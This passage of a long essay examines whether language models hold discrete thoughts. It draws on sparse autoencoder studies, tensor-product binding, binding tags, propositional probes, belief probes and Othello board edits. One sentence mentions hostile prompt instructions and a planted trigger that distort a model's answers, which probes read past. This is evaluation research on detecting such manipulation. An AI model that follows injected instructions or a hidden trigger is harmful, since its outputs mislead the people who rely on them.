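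Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for effects like this in GPT-2. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

To test whether the dictionaries were complete, they used a method they call stitching, which adds entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. The error fell for some entries, which carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose for others, which duplicated information it already had. The 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", for example, while the closest entry in the 768-entry dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. In all, 657 of the 1,536 entries had no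 close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. The error kept falling all the way to the largest dictionary, so none of the eight was shown to be complete.

To test whether entries are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they called a meta-autoencoder, on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four parts from a new dictionary of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of an entry's parts picked the entry's own description from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance.

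This is good evidence that many entries are composites, but the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so something in the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. The decomposition also doesn't look like an analysis of a thought into its ingredients, because a capital E isn't part of anyone's concept of Einstein.

The penalty also helps to explain a fault that David Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. In Paulo and Belrose's example, a dictionary has a general entry for words that start with L and a specific entry for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but if the specific entry's direction includes the direction for the initial L, it can rebuild the vector alone, and the general entry stays inactive. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in the autoencoders they trained, though they warn that the available measure may not suit those autoencoders.

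Absorption can make the presence test miss content that the network represents. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for "it is raining" and another for "it is raining and the bus is late". The first entry might not activate exactly when the network represents both the rain and the late bus. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the content about rain was absent, although a probe trained to detect rain would still succeed on the same vector. This resembles the imaginary organism's state beta, except that here the part with the narrower content may be missing only from the readout.

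### The strong feature hypothesis

In his 2024 essay *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that some or many of the features a network uses are single directions in its activation space, and the strong claim is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thinks there is now considerable evidence for the weak claim but that the strong one is speculative. He adds that much work on autoencoders also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without knowing the rest of the network. A large enough dictionary of directions would be a complete list of a model's active contents only if both this assumption and the strong claim were true.

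Smith is not sure how many researchers firmly hold the strong claim, but he thinks some research plans depend on it, such as the proposal to list every feature and check whether each is safe. He argues against the assumption of simple meanings with the example of a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. The variable has a definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. He also borrows Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player or a network may follow the rule for how knights move because many small mechanisms together produce the right moves, with no separate state that represents the rule.

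Larger dictionaries will not by themselves show whether readouts find units or impose them. Smith repeats Leo Gao's point that a large enough autoencoder could have one entry for every data point. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active entry, and its user would conclude that the model has exactly one thought at a time. The user would reach the same conclusion about any network, so the result would not be evidence about this one in particular.

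Someone who thinks that occurrent thoughts are discrete needs only the weak claim, which is enough to say that a network can have some separate active contents. They would need the strong claim to say that all the active contents are separate, or to count them from a list of features.

### Circles, curves and triangles

Some contents seem to need more than one direction. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and colleagues that, in GPT-2, a cluster of autoencoder entries reconstructs the vectors for the days of the week as a circle.

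Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. A dictionary could have one entry per day, with exactly one active at a time. It could instead have four entries, a positive and a negative one for each axis of the plane, and combine them to reach any point. Rotating the axes by any angle gives an equally good set, so training with different seeds could easily produce different sets. None of the axis entries would mean anything on its own. The seven-entry dictionary is easier to understand, but it leaves out that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

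The circle also limits what the network can represent at once. If the vectors for Monday and Thursday are both present in this plane, they add up to a short vector, 0.45 long, that points halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. Nothing in the plane then shows which two days were combined. The network could avoid this by storing the two days in different tokens' vectors. But within one vector, the circle can represent only one day at a time, and it makes more sense to treat the whole circle as the unit than any direction in it.

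How an autoencoder divides such a shape depends on its settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Usha Bhalla and colleagues built data from known manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) in a 128-dimensional space. When about four entries were active at a time, a small group covered the part of the space that each shape occupied. When many more were active, redundant entries covered each point and individual entries became less specific. An autoencoder can also break a shape into pieces, with almost entirely different entries active in neighbouring regions. Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the shapes by analysing the entries as groups.

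*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) cites work by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found that a transformer represents character counts on curved manifolds. Levinson looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A "belief" here is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of the process producing the text. If there are three possible states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, where the corners represent certainty and the centre represents complete ignorance. Earlier researchers had found such triangles in transformers trained on artificial sequences.

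Levinson used a public autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-9B, grouped entries with related directions, and found 13 groups whose activity fitted a triangle or a pyramid. Separate entries that each cover part of a region can also look like a triangle, so he tested whether position in the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single entry in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. By his reported p-values, none of three random comparison groups passed, although one of his captions says one did.

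Levinson could describe the corners of only one of the five groups reliably enough to test by intervention. That group seemed to track grammatical person, such as whether a text uses "I" or "they". When he pushed the model towards a corner, the text matched that corner's description with a score of 0.419. The random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358, so the margin is small, and he calls the findings preliminary.

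If such triangles are real, the presence test fails inside each one, as it does for maps, because the three probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. A model near the middle of the triangle has a single state that concerns all three possibilities, so crediting it with three thoughts would be misleading.

Different triangles can still be separate from one another. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by two simple artificial agents that respond to each other. To predict these sequences well, a model has to track the hidden state of each agent. Linear probes recovered the ideal probabilities for both agents almost perfectly, and each agent's probabilities lay in their own subspace, a lower-dimensional part of the activation space.

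The separate storage saves space. If each agent has three memory states and the second can take three actions, a single joint representation needs up to 26 dimensions, while separate ones need 10. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced one agent's probabilities with those from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct ones for the new combination. The method did not work for every process they tried, and merging some of the tokens could destroy the separation. Even so, the active contents in this case come in two parts that an experimenter can change one at a time, although each part varies continuously.

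### Whether better methods bring agreement

Critics of the seed studies attribute the disagreement between runs to immature methods. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to prioritise consistency and show that autoencoders with the TopK rule can reach an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from different runs. This figure is more compatible with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent than it appears, because the average can be high even when a large minority of features match poorly. For example, it would also be 0.80 if 60 per cent of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53.

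Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between autoencoders rises with training. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features falls as training continues, then levels off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Larger dictionaries reduced agreement in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, so there is no sign that scale alone will make all autoencoders learn the same list of features. Replacing the TopK rule with the older ReLU and penalty design cut the share of unstable features to between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent, but those autoencoders explained 83 to 86 per cent of the variance, against 89 per cent for the standard TopK version.

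Hillar and Sommer's theorem suggests another remedy: replacing the simple encoder with a proper search for the best sparse code. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, do this for each activation vector. They recovered artificial dictionaries almost perfectly in 16 settings. On real vision and language models, their dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6 per cent better than the average of six kinds of autoencoder, and feature strengths agreed 35.9 per cent better. This supports the suspicion that the encoder causes much of the trouble. But a search that always finds the same dictionary could still find contents that no later layer can read, which is partly why Bricken and colleagues kept the encoder simple.

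*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) counts two matching features from different seeds as equivalent if deleting either has the same effect on the output. It recommends reporting this equivalence alongside the similarity of the features' directions. In the vision model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs were equivalent in layer 11 than in layer 6. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations. Its autoencoders gave different dictionaries when trained with different seeds, but a measure of how localised the causal effects are stayed much the same from one trained network to another.

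Another reply is that coarse and fine features are compatible. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from evidence that language models represent a corgi as the sum of a direction for "dog" and a direction for its breed. Their autoencoder has a general entry for each broad concept, with a small autoencoder attached that runs only when that entry is active. Trained on Gemma 2-2B, it learned a general feature for marriage with narrower ones for divorce and engagement, and reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder did. A small dictionary with an entry for "dog" and a large one with an entry for "corgi" would then both be right, at different levels of detail.

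This reply works for kinds and subkinds, such as dog and corgi, but a blue square is not a subkind of blue in that sense. "Blue" and "square" are independent, and a dictionary that merges them into one entry doesn't show that the network could combine either with something else. In such cases, one dictionary can be closer to the truth than another even if both reconstruct the vector equally well.

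### What a change of readout leaves in place

In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, roughly half of the features reappear when the seed changes, and that half accounts for most of what the dictionary contributes to the model's predictions. This is a reason to reject the idea that the units are entirely the researchers' invention, but a weaker reason to accept them as the right units, because a fault in the method will recur with every seed. The most stable autoencoders are the ReLU ones trained with the sparsity penalty, which is lower for a single "blue square" feature than for separate "blue" and "square" features.

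Any count of contents is sensitive to the size of the dictionary and to whether single directions are replaced with circles and triangles. The finding that different regions of the activation space carry different contents, which an experimenter can read and sometimes change separately, is more robust. If the content about the rain lies in one subspace and the content about the bus in another, any good readout will probably keep them apart. Whether the content about the bus is a single thought or several is much more likely to depend on the readout.

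Researchers can choose between readouts without relying on their own taste by checking which divisions of the vector affect what the network's later layers compute. If a later layer uses the colour of the square to answer a question about colour, and would do the same for a blue circle, then "blue" is a unit for that network, whatever entries the autoencoder has. Readouts chosen this way might still disagree, because different layers could divide the same vector differently. A content could then be separate for one part of the network and merged with others for another part. I think this is likely in large language models, and it would mean that discreteness comes in degrees, with the broad contents of a vector more clearly separate than their finer details.

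## Whether active features combine into propositions

Even if researchers agreed on a readout and could list every concept active in a language model at a given moment, they still would not know what the model was thinking. Chalmers imagines a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. It could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding "not" to the list isn't enough, because a list containing "kill", "not", "humans" and "robots" doesn't show whether the humans or the robots are to be spared.

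A list of active features lacks binding, meaning it doesn't show which concepts belong together. "Ann loves Bill" and "Bill loves Ann" involve the same three concepts, so the sum of the three feature directions is the same for both. A model could therefore have perfectly separate concepts without having separate thoughts.

A network would not need binding if it had one direction for each whole proposition, but Chalmers rejects this idea. With a thousand names and a hundred verbs, propositions of the form "Ann loves Bill" alone would require 100 million directions.

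### Multiplying names by roles

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a general method for representing structures with vectors. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "Ann loves Bill", Ann fills the role of lover and Bill the role of loved. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table of numbers called their tensor product. It then adds up the tables for all the roles.

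Small vectors are enough to show how this works. Let the fillers and roles be

$$\text{Ann} = (5, 5), \quad \text{Bill} = (5, -5), \quad r_{\text{lover}} = (0.6, 0.8), \quad r_{\text{loved}} = (0.8, -0.6)$$

Without roles, the sum of Ann and Bill is (10, 0) whoever loves whom. With roles, "Ann loves Bill" is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 1 \\ -1 & 7 \end{pmatrix}$$

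The first table is Ann times the lover role, and the second is Bill times the loved role. "Bill loves Ann" comes out differently:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ -3 & -4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -3 \\ 4 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 1 \\ 1 & -7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The example leaves out the verb, which would take a third role.

To find out who does the loving, the network multiplies the table by the lover role. For "Ann loves Bill", the first row gives 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 and the second gives −1 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 5. The result is (5, 5), which is exactly Ann. Multiplying by the loved role gives (5, −5), which is Bill. In general, if $M$ is the table and $f_i$ is the filler of role $i$,

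$$M r_j = f_j \,(r_j \cdot r_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(r_i \cdot r_j)$$

Unbinding is exact when the role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. The first term is then the filler and the rest is zero. If the two roles overlapped by 0.5, unbinding the lover role would return Ann plus half of Bill, or (7.5, 2.5). That is still nearer to Ann than to Bill, but it equals neither. The formula matches the one for recall from an associative memory, so a tensor product is in effect a small associative memory that the network holds in its activations and can rewrite at every moment.

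### Two propositions in one sum

Tensor products keep the parts of one proposition apart, but they do not by themselves keep two propositions apart. Suppose a network adds the table for "Ann loves Bill" to the table for "Carl loves Dora". The total is

$$(\text{Ann} + \text{Carl})\, r_{\text{lover}}^{\top} + (\text{Bill} + \text{Dora})\, r_{\text{loved}}^{\top}$$

When a network adds together features for lovers and people loved, "Ann loves Bill" and "Carl loves Dora" produce the same sum as "Ann loves Dora" and "Carl loves Bill". You can tell from the sum who the two lovers are and who the two people loved are, but not who loves whom. This is von der Malsburg's superposition catastrophe again, at the level of propositions.

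The remedy is to give each proposition its own mark, for example by multiplying its table by a further vector, $p_1$ for the first proposition and $p_2$ for the second. If these vectors are orthonormal too, one can subtract a whole proposition from the sum and leave the other unchanged. Several thoughts in one vector could then pass the presence test. However, each further factor multiplies the number of entries. With fillers of 100 numbers, roles of 10 and marks of 10, the vector needs 10,000 entries, about as many as Chalmers guesses for the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet.

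### Whether the parts of a sum are really there

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin (1990), responding to earlier versions of Smolensky's proposal, objected that the parts of such a sum are not genuine parts. In a written sentence, or in the sentence-like mental code that Fodor believed in, one expression is a constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. Nobody can write "Ann loves Bill" without writing "Ann". But the table for "Ann loves Bill" contains the numbers 7, 1, −1 and 7, and does not contain Ann's vector, (5, 5), which would occur only if a later step extracted it. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that does not occur cannot cause anything, so if the network behaved as though it were sensitive to Ann's place in the sum, the sum's constituents could not explain that behavior.

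Smolensky's fullest reply came in 1995. He accepted that constituents do no causal work of their own in his networks, where individual activations and weights do all of it, but denied that they must do such work in order to explain anything. The weights can have a structure that matches the structure of the representations, and the network's behaviour then follows a rule about constituents even though no step handles one alone. The example above can illustrate this. Multiplying the table for "Ann loves Bill" by

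$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.28 \\ 0.28 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives exactly the table for "Bill loves Ann". The same four weights exchange lover and loved for any pair of names. Neither name appears by itself at any point, yet the simplest description of what the weights do mentions both roles.

Fodor and McLaughlin's condition seems too strict. By the same standard, the voltage in an aerial would not contain a radio station's signal until a receiver picked it out. But they have a point about what determines the right division, because 7, 1, −1 and 7 are also the sum of many other pairs of tables. The division into Ann and Bill is the right one for a network only if its weights respond to those role vectors. An experimenter can check this by replacing one filler's term in the sum and seeing whether the network behaves as if only that filler had changed.

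Smolensky's reply does not answer a second part of the objection. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted to know why minds must be able to think both "Ann loves Bill" and "Bill loves Ann" if they can think either. Showing that a network can be built with both abilities does not explain why no mind has only one of them.

### The systematicity challenge in 2026

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem in 1988 under the name of systematicity. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) restates it with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A network might handle this language with a list of four unstructured items, which is probably the most efficient way to do it. But if every mind that knows the language knows all four sentences, the list doesn't explain why. Treating each sentence as two terms and a relation does explain it, because a system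 that can build aRb from those parts can by default build bRa as well. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone could contrive a symbolic system that blocks one of the combinations, but its rules would have to be more complicated.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then examine a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented as meeting the challenge. It is a transformer trained on many small artificial languages, in which some made-up words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating the previous disc three times. They find that it struggles with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaves unsystematically even on many problems of the kinds it was trained on. This result concerns one small model and training method, so it is weak evidence about what large language models can do.

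Correct outputs would not settle whether a network's active features combine into propositions, because the network may reach them by a shortcut. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) point out that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about the structure of representations, whereas most benchmarks test only a model's outputs. They compare this to experiments in which animals seemed to grasp the relation "same" but were responding to how varied the displays were. They therefore recommend looking inside the model as well.

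The four-sentence example also shows that structure and discreteness are different properties. A network with an unstructured state for each sentence would have four discrete contents but no parts to combine. A network can also have discrete concepts without discrete propositions, as the sum of "Ann loves Bill" and "Carl loves Dora" illustrates.

### How language models tag what belongs together

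Language models have to solve the binding problem whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. The pairings of names and countries are new in each passage, so a model must hold them in its activations rather than its weights.

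Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag to each word's activations. For the $k$-th person $e$ and the $k$-th country $a$, the activations are

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ represents the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and $b$ is a tag that depends only on which pair the word belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches Bob's.

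The experiments used LLaMA-30b, mostly with passages about two people, such as Alice and Bob. When the activations for Alice's country were replaced with those for another country from a different passage, and the rest were held fixed, the model gave answers about Alice that fitted the new country and answered questions about Bob as before. In another experiment, the position information was altered so that the model treated each person's name as standing where the other's had been. This made almost no difference, so the model was not simply matching words by their order.

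Finally they swapped only the tags, which they estimated by averaging differences between activations over many passages. Without any swap, the model gave the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time. When they swapped the tags on the two countries, or on the two people, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, because it now paired Alice with Bob's country. When they swapped both sets of tags, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

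The tags also work outside the task they come from. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent), and then put in tags estimated from other tasks. Tags from a task about fruit restored accuracy to 80 per cent and tags from one about coloured shapes to 71 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task. Tags from a task built on short biographies, where the answers are several tokens long, reached only 47 per cent. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model uses another mechanism, so the tags are common but not universal. The model also confused two pairs when their tags lay close together, so interference affects bindings as well as features.

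These tags are added to the content, whereas Smolensky's roles are multiplied with it. Addition could not bind two pairs within one vector, because Alice plus tag 1 plus Bob plus tag 2 is the same sum as Alice plus tag 2 plus Bob plus tag 1. It works in a language model because each word has its own residual stream, so Alice's tag never has to share a vector with Bob's. The model therefore relies on keeping the parts of a proposition in different streams, and the experiments do not show that a single activation vector can hold two bound propositions.

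### Reading whole propositions

A readout that uses the tags can recover propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this with what they call propositional probes, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024). A first set of probes checks each token's activations for a name, a country, an occupation or a food, and outputs nothing if no reading is high enough. A second step then matches each country, occupation or food to the name with the closest tag and outputs the pair as a proposition. Chalmers gives LivesIn(Greg, Italy) as an example.

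To compare the tags, Feng and colleagues needed to know which part of the activation space holds them. They took a passage with two facts and moved the two name tags to their midpoint and the two country tags to theirs, so that the model could only guess which name went with which country. Then they shifted a name in one direction and a country in another, and measured whether the probability of the right answer rose above one half. They computed the second derivative of this probability, which gives a matrix of how strongly each pair of directions restores the answer. A few of its dimensions account for most of the effect. Swapping two people's activations within that small subspace exchanged the facts about them. This also worked in passages with three people, although the researchers had found the subspace using only two.

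Feng and colleagues trained the probes on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2, using passages made from simple templates, each stating six facts about two people. They then tested the probes on versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They scored the probes with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions that two lists share by the number that appear in either. A probe that found five of the six facts and added one falsehood would score 5/7, or 0.71. The probes came within 10 per cent of the score from questioning the model directly. They also did better than the model's own answers when hostile instructions in the prompt, a planted trigger or gender bias distorted those answers.

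Feng and colleagues supplied the list of names, countries, occupations and foods, so the probes cannot detect a proposition that the researchers did not anticipate. The probes also do not detect the relation between a name and a country. Every country in these passages is somewhere a person lives, so "Italy" bound to "Greg" always yields LivesIn(Greg, Italy). If the text said that Greg had been deported from Italy, the procedure would presumably yield the same result. It also has no step for detecting "not". A probe of this kind could show that "kill" is bound to "humans" without answering Chalmers's question.

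Other probes suggest that a model's activations contain information about negation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that classify propositions such as contains(chest, key) as true, false or unknown given the text so far. The researcher must again choose which propositions to test.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested a less specific property, whether a whole statement is coherent. One pair of statements described an object that is "entirely red and not red" and an object that is red on one side and not red on the other. The two statements share nearly all their concepts. In the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B, a linear probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group) of 0.79. Classifiers that used only the words or the length of the statement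 scored between 0.49 and 0.54, close to chance. The model therefore seems to represent something about how the concepts fit together. But the study used only 85 prompts, and the coherent statement in each family was the control, so the probe may have detected some other difference between the controls and the rest. Lee did not test whether the model uses this information.

### Longer passages and more relations

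Two people with one fact each make an easy case, and later results from harder cases are more complicated. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages of several sentences in which each person has several attributes, such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm". They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so a city might belong to person 2 and relation 2. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a few directions in the activations of the attribute's token predicted both numbers almost perfectly. Plotted on the two main directions, the attributes fall into a grid, with one cell for each pair of a person and a relation.

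Dai and colleagues then moved an attribute's activations around this plane and asked the model for the attribute. The model's score for the correct answer was highest when the activations were in the right cell and declined smoothly towards the edges. Pushing activations further along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while similar pushes in random directions had little effect. When they shifted the relation number in the question by one, the model's score for the original answer fell and its score for the neighbouring attribute rose.

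In the proposed mechanism, the model takes a person number and a relation number from the question, combines them in the last token's vector, and then looks for the attribute with the same pair of numbers. The vector from which the model answers would then hold this pair as an address, and the parts of the proposition would stay at other tokens. Before the model retrieved the answer, that vector would not contain the thought that Jose lives in Berlin.

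But order of appearance cannot be the whole mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten binding tasks, and found that position works well for items near the beginning or end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also use the content of the word they are asked about and a direct pointer to the answer. The same fact may therefore be bound in three ways at once. Erasing a binding tag could leave the proposition in place, which makes it harder to identify a given proposition's vehicle.

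### Whether anything marks a content as believed

A thought requires an attitude as well as a complete proposition. Judging that Greg lives in Italy, hoping that he does and supposing it for the sake of argument are different states with the same content. Chalmers illustrates this with a proposition that disparages a group of people. It matters a great deal whether a system represents that proposition as a goal, as part of its model of the world, or as an assumption in conditional reasoning.

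Nearly all the evidence concerns belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for an internal state that represents belief. The state should be mostly right (Accuracy), be internally consistent (Coherence), work across topics (Uniformity) and affect the model's output (Use).

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied these criteria to linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the units that make up the attention step. Large models did well on Accuracy. They also met the Use criterion, because pushing their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that agreed across subjects, but Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing propositional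 attitudes to language models on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

Moderate coherence weakens the evidence that a direction marks belief, because a direction that sometimes marks both a statement and its negation as true is partly tracking something else. The criteria describe how to recognise a belief, but not how to distinguish it from other attitudes to the same content. Suppositions also have to cohere with one another, and they guide inference. Someone who supposes that Greg lives in Italy, for example, goes on to infer that he lives in Europe. Only the demand for accuracy clearly separates suppositions from beliefs, because people often suppose what they know to be false. Wants differ from beliefs in that people mostly want what is not yet the case. An accurate marker of truth would therefore identify neither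 suppositions nor wants, which could be detected only if something else in the model marked them.

Attitudes might be marked in the same way as roles. Chalmers suggests that some sparse-autoencoder features could specify attitudes such as goals or probabilities, and that some method of combination could bind them to propositions, though he finds no clear sign of this in published work. In Smolensky's scheme, "wanted" would be another role vector, and the proposition would be its filler. Or perhaps no part of the activations marks the attitude. The same representation of Greg in Italy might count as a belief when later layers use it to answer questions and as a goal when they use it to choose actions. The two attitudes would then have different effects but the same activation pattern, so even a complete list of active contents would not be enough to distinguish them.

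### The grain at which discreteness has been shown

The evidence for concepts is fairly good. Researchers have removed or replaced individual concepts, such as Arabic script or the name of a country, and found that the model's behaviour changed as expected.

The evidence for propositions is narrower. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, the fact about Alice changed while the fact about Bob stayed the same, which satisfies the presence test. The experiments also satisfy the content test, because the matching tags link Alice only to France. These results cover simple facts that pair a person or thing with an attribute and that the text states outright, usually two or three at a time. Each proposition is also spread over at least two tokens and shares parts with others, so its vehicle is not a single pattern. Replacing the activations for "Greg" would change what the model represents about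 where Greg lives, what he does and what he eats. This dependence is no more of a problem than in Henry's case, since he could not believe anything about his car keys without some grasp of what keys are.

Nobody has shown as much for propositions with "not", "if" or "everyone" in them, for propositions inside other propositions, such as Ann's belief that Bill is late, or for several propositions bound within one vector. Nor has anyone shown it for attitudes such as belief and hope, which people ordinarily treat as part of what distinguishes one thought from another. For the woman at the bus stop, the main gap may be the attitude more than the binding. "It is raining" has hardly any parts to combine, so one feature might represent the whole content, but a feature for rain would also be active if she were only hoping for it.

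## Whether one active content can act while another stays idle

The causal question is whether one of two equally active contents in an activation vector can produce the output while the other plays no part, as when Clouseau's thought about the hotel alone leads him to conclude that the butler is lying. Probes and sparse autoencoders cannot settle this, because they detect a content whether or not later layers use it. Researchers have to change the vector and observe the effect on the output.

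### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1 that carries some content, and let $h$ be an activation vector. Researchers can intervene on the content in three ways:

$$\text{removing:}\quad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$\text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{swapping:}\quad h' = h + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Removing a content deletes the vector's component along $v$. Adding, often called steering, moves the vector along $v$ by an amount $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses. In a swap, the researcher also runs the model on a second input, whose vector is $h_s$, and replaces the original vector's component along $v$ with that of $h_s$. If one passage says that a hotel is closed and another says that it is open, a swap can change what the vector represents about the hotel and preserve what it represents about the rest of the passage. When a content takes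 up several dimensions, researchers swap a whole subspace.

Removing one thought at a time cannot show which thought produces Clouseau's suspicion. In the hotel-first network described earlier, the suspicion is $f_H + \text{ReLU}(f_T - f_H)$, and removing either thought leaves it at 1. But a researcher can also hold the ReLU term at its original value of zero, which blocks the spare route. Removing the thought of the hotel then cuts the suspicion to 0, while removing the thought of the train leaves it at 1. In the train-first network the results are reversed. Combining the two interventions therefore distinguishes networks that Clark's rule and Dennett's interpreter could not. This is harder in a trained network, because researchers must find the routes first.

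### Editing one square of a board

One of the earliest clear results comes from the network mentioned earlier that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

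Probes recovered the state of all 64 squares from the network's 512-number vector for the latest move, with errors on 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer. Li and colleagues then edited one square at a time. They adjusted the vector in small steps until the probe's output showed a different state for that square, and repeated this in the later layers. Across 1,000 positions, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes per position when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, so the network was not recalling games from its training.

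Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a simpler method. Li and colleagues had failed to read the colours of the discs with linear probes. Nanda and colleagues found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. To flip a disc, they added the matching direction at each layer, which left 0.10 mistakes per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Pushing a square towards "empty" erased its disc and left 0.02 mistakes, compared with 2.73.

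These edits show that single squares have effects, but the causal test also needs squares that are represented but have little effect. Li and colleagues' latent saliency maps provide examples. They took the network's top predicted move, edited each square in turn, and measured how far the probability of that move fell. In the network trained on random legal moves, the squares that made the move legal mattered a great deal, and in almost all cases the others mattered less. The vector represents all 64 squares, but a disc in a far corner has little to do with that move, though it would matter for a different one.

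Clouseau's problem also arises in Othello. A move can be legal both because it traps discs in a row and because it traps others in a diagonal. Editing one line leaves the move legal, so an experimenter who edits single squares could conclude that neither line influenced the prediction.

The result is limited evidence about superposition because the network can represent the squares without overlap. A square with three possible states needs at most two dimensions, so the whole board needs at most 128 of the 512. Passing the causal test under these conditions doesn't show that a vector would pass if its features had to overlap.

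Later researchers have mostly checked whether the board representation is real. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the same data. With the full set of random games, all seven made an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for linear maps from one model's vectors to another's, in some cases without specifying which vectors corresponded, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy. This answers the worry that a probe may create the structure it is meant to detect. But models can represent the board similarly without using each square in the same way, so the causal claim still depends on the edits.

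### From Dallas to Austin

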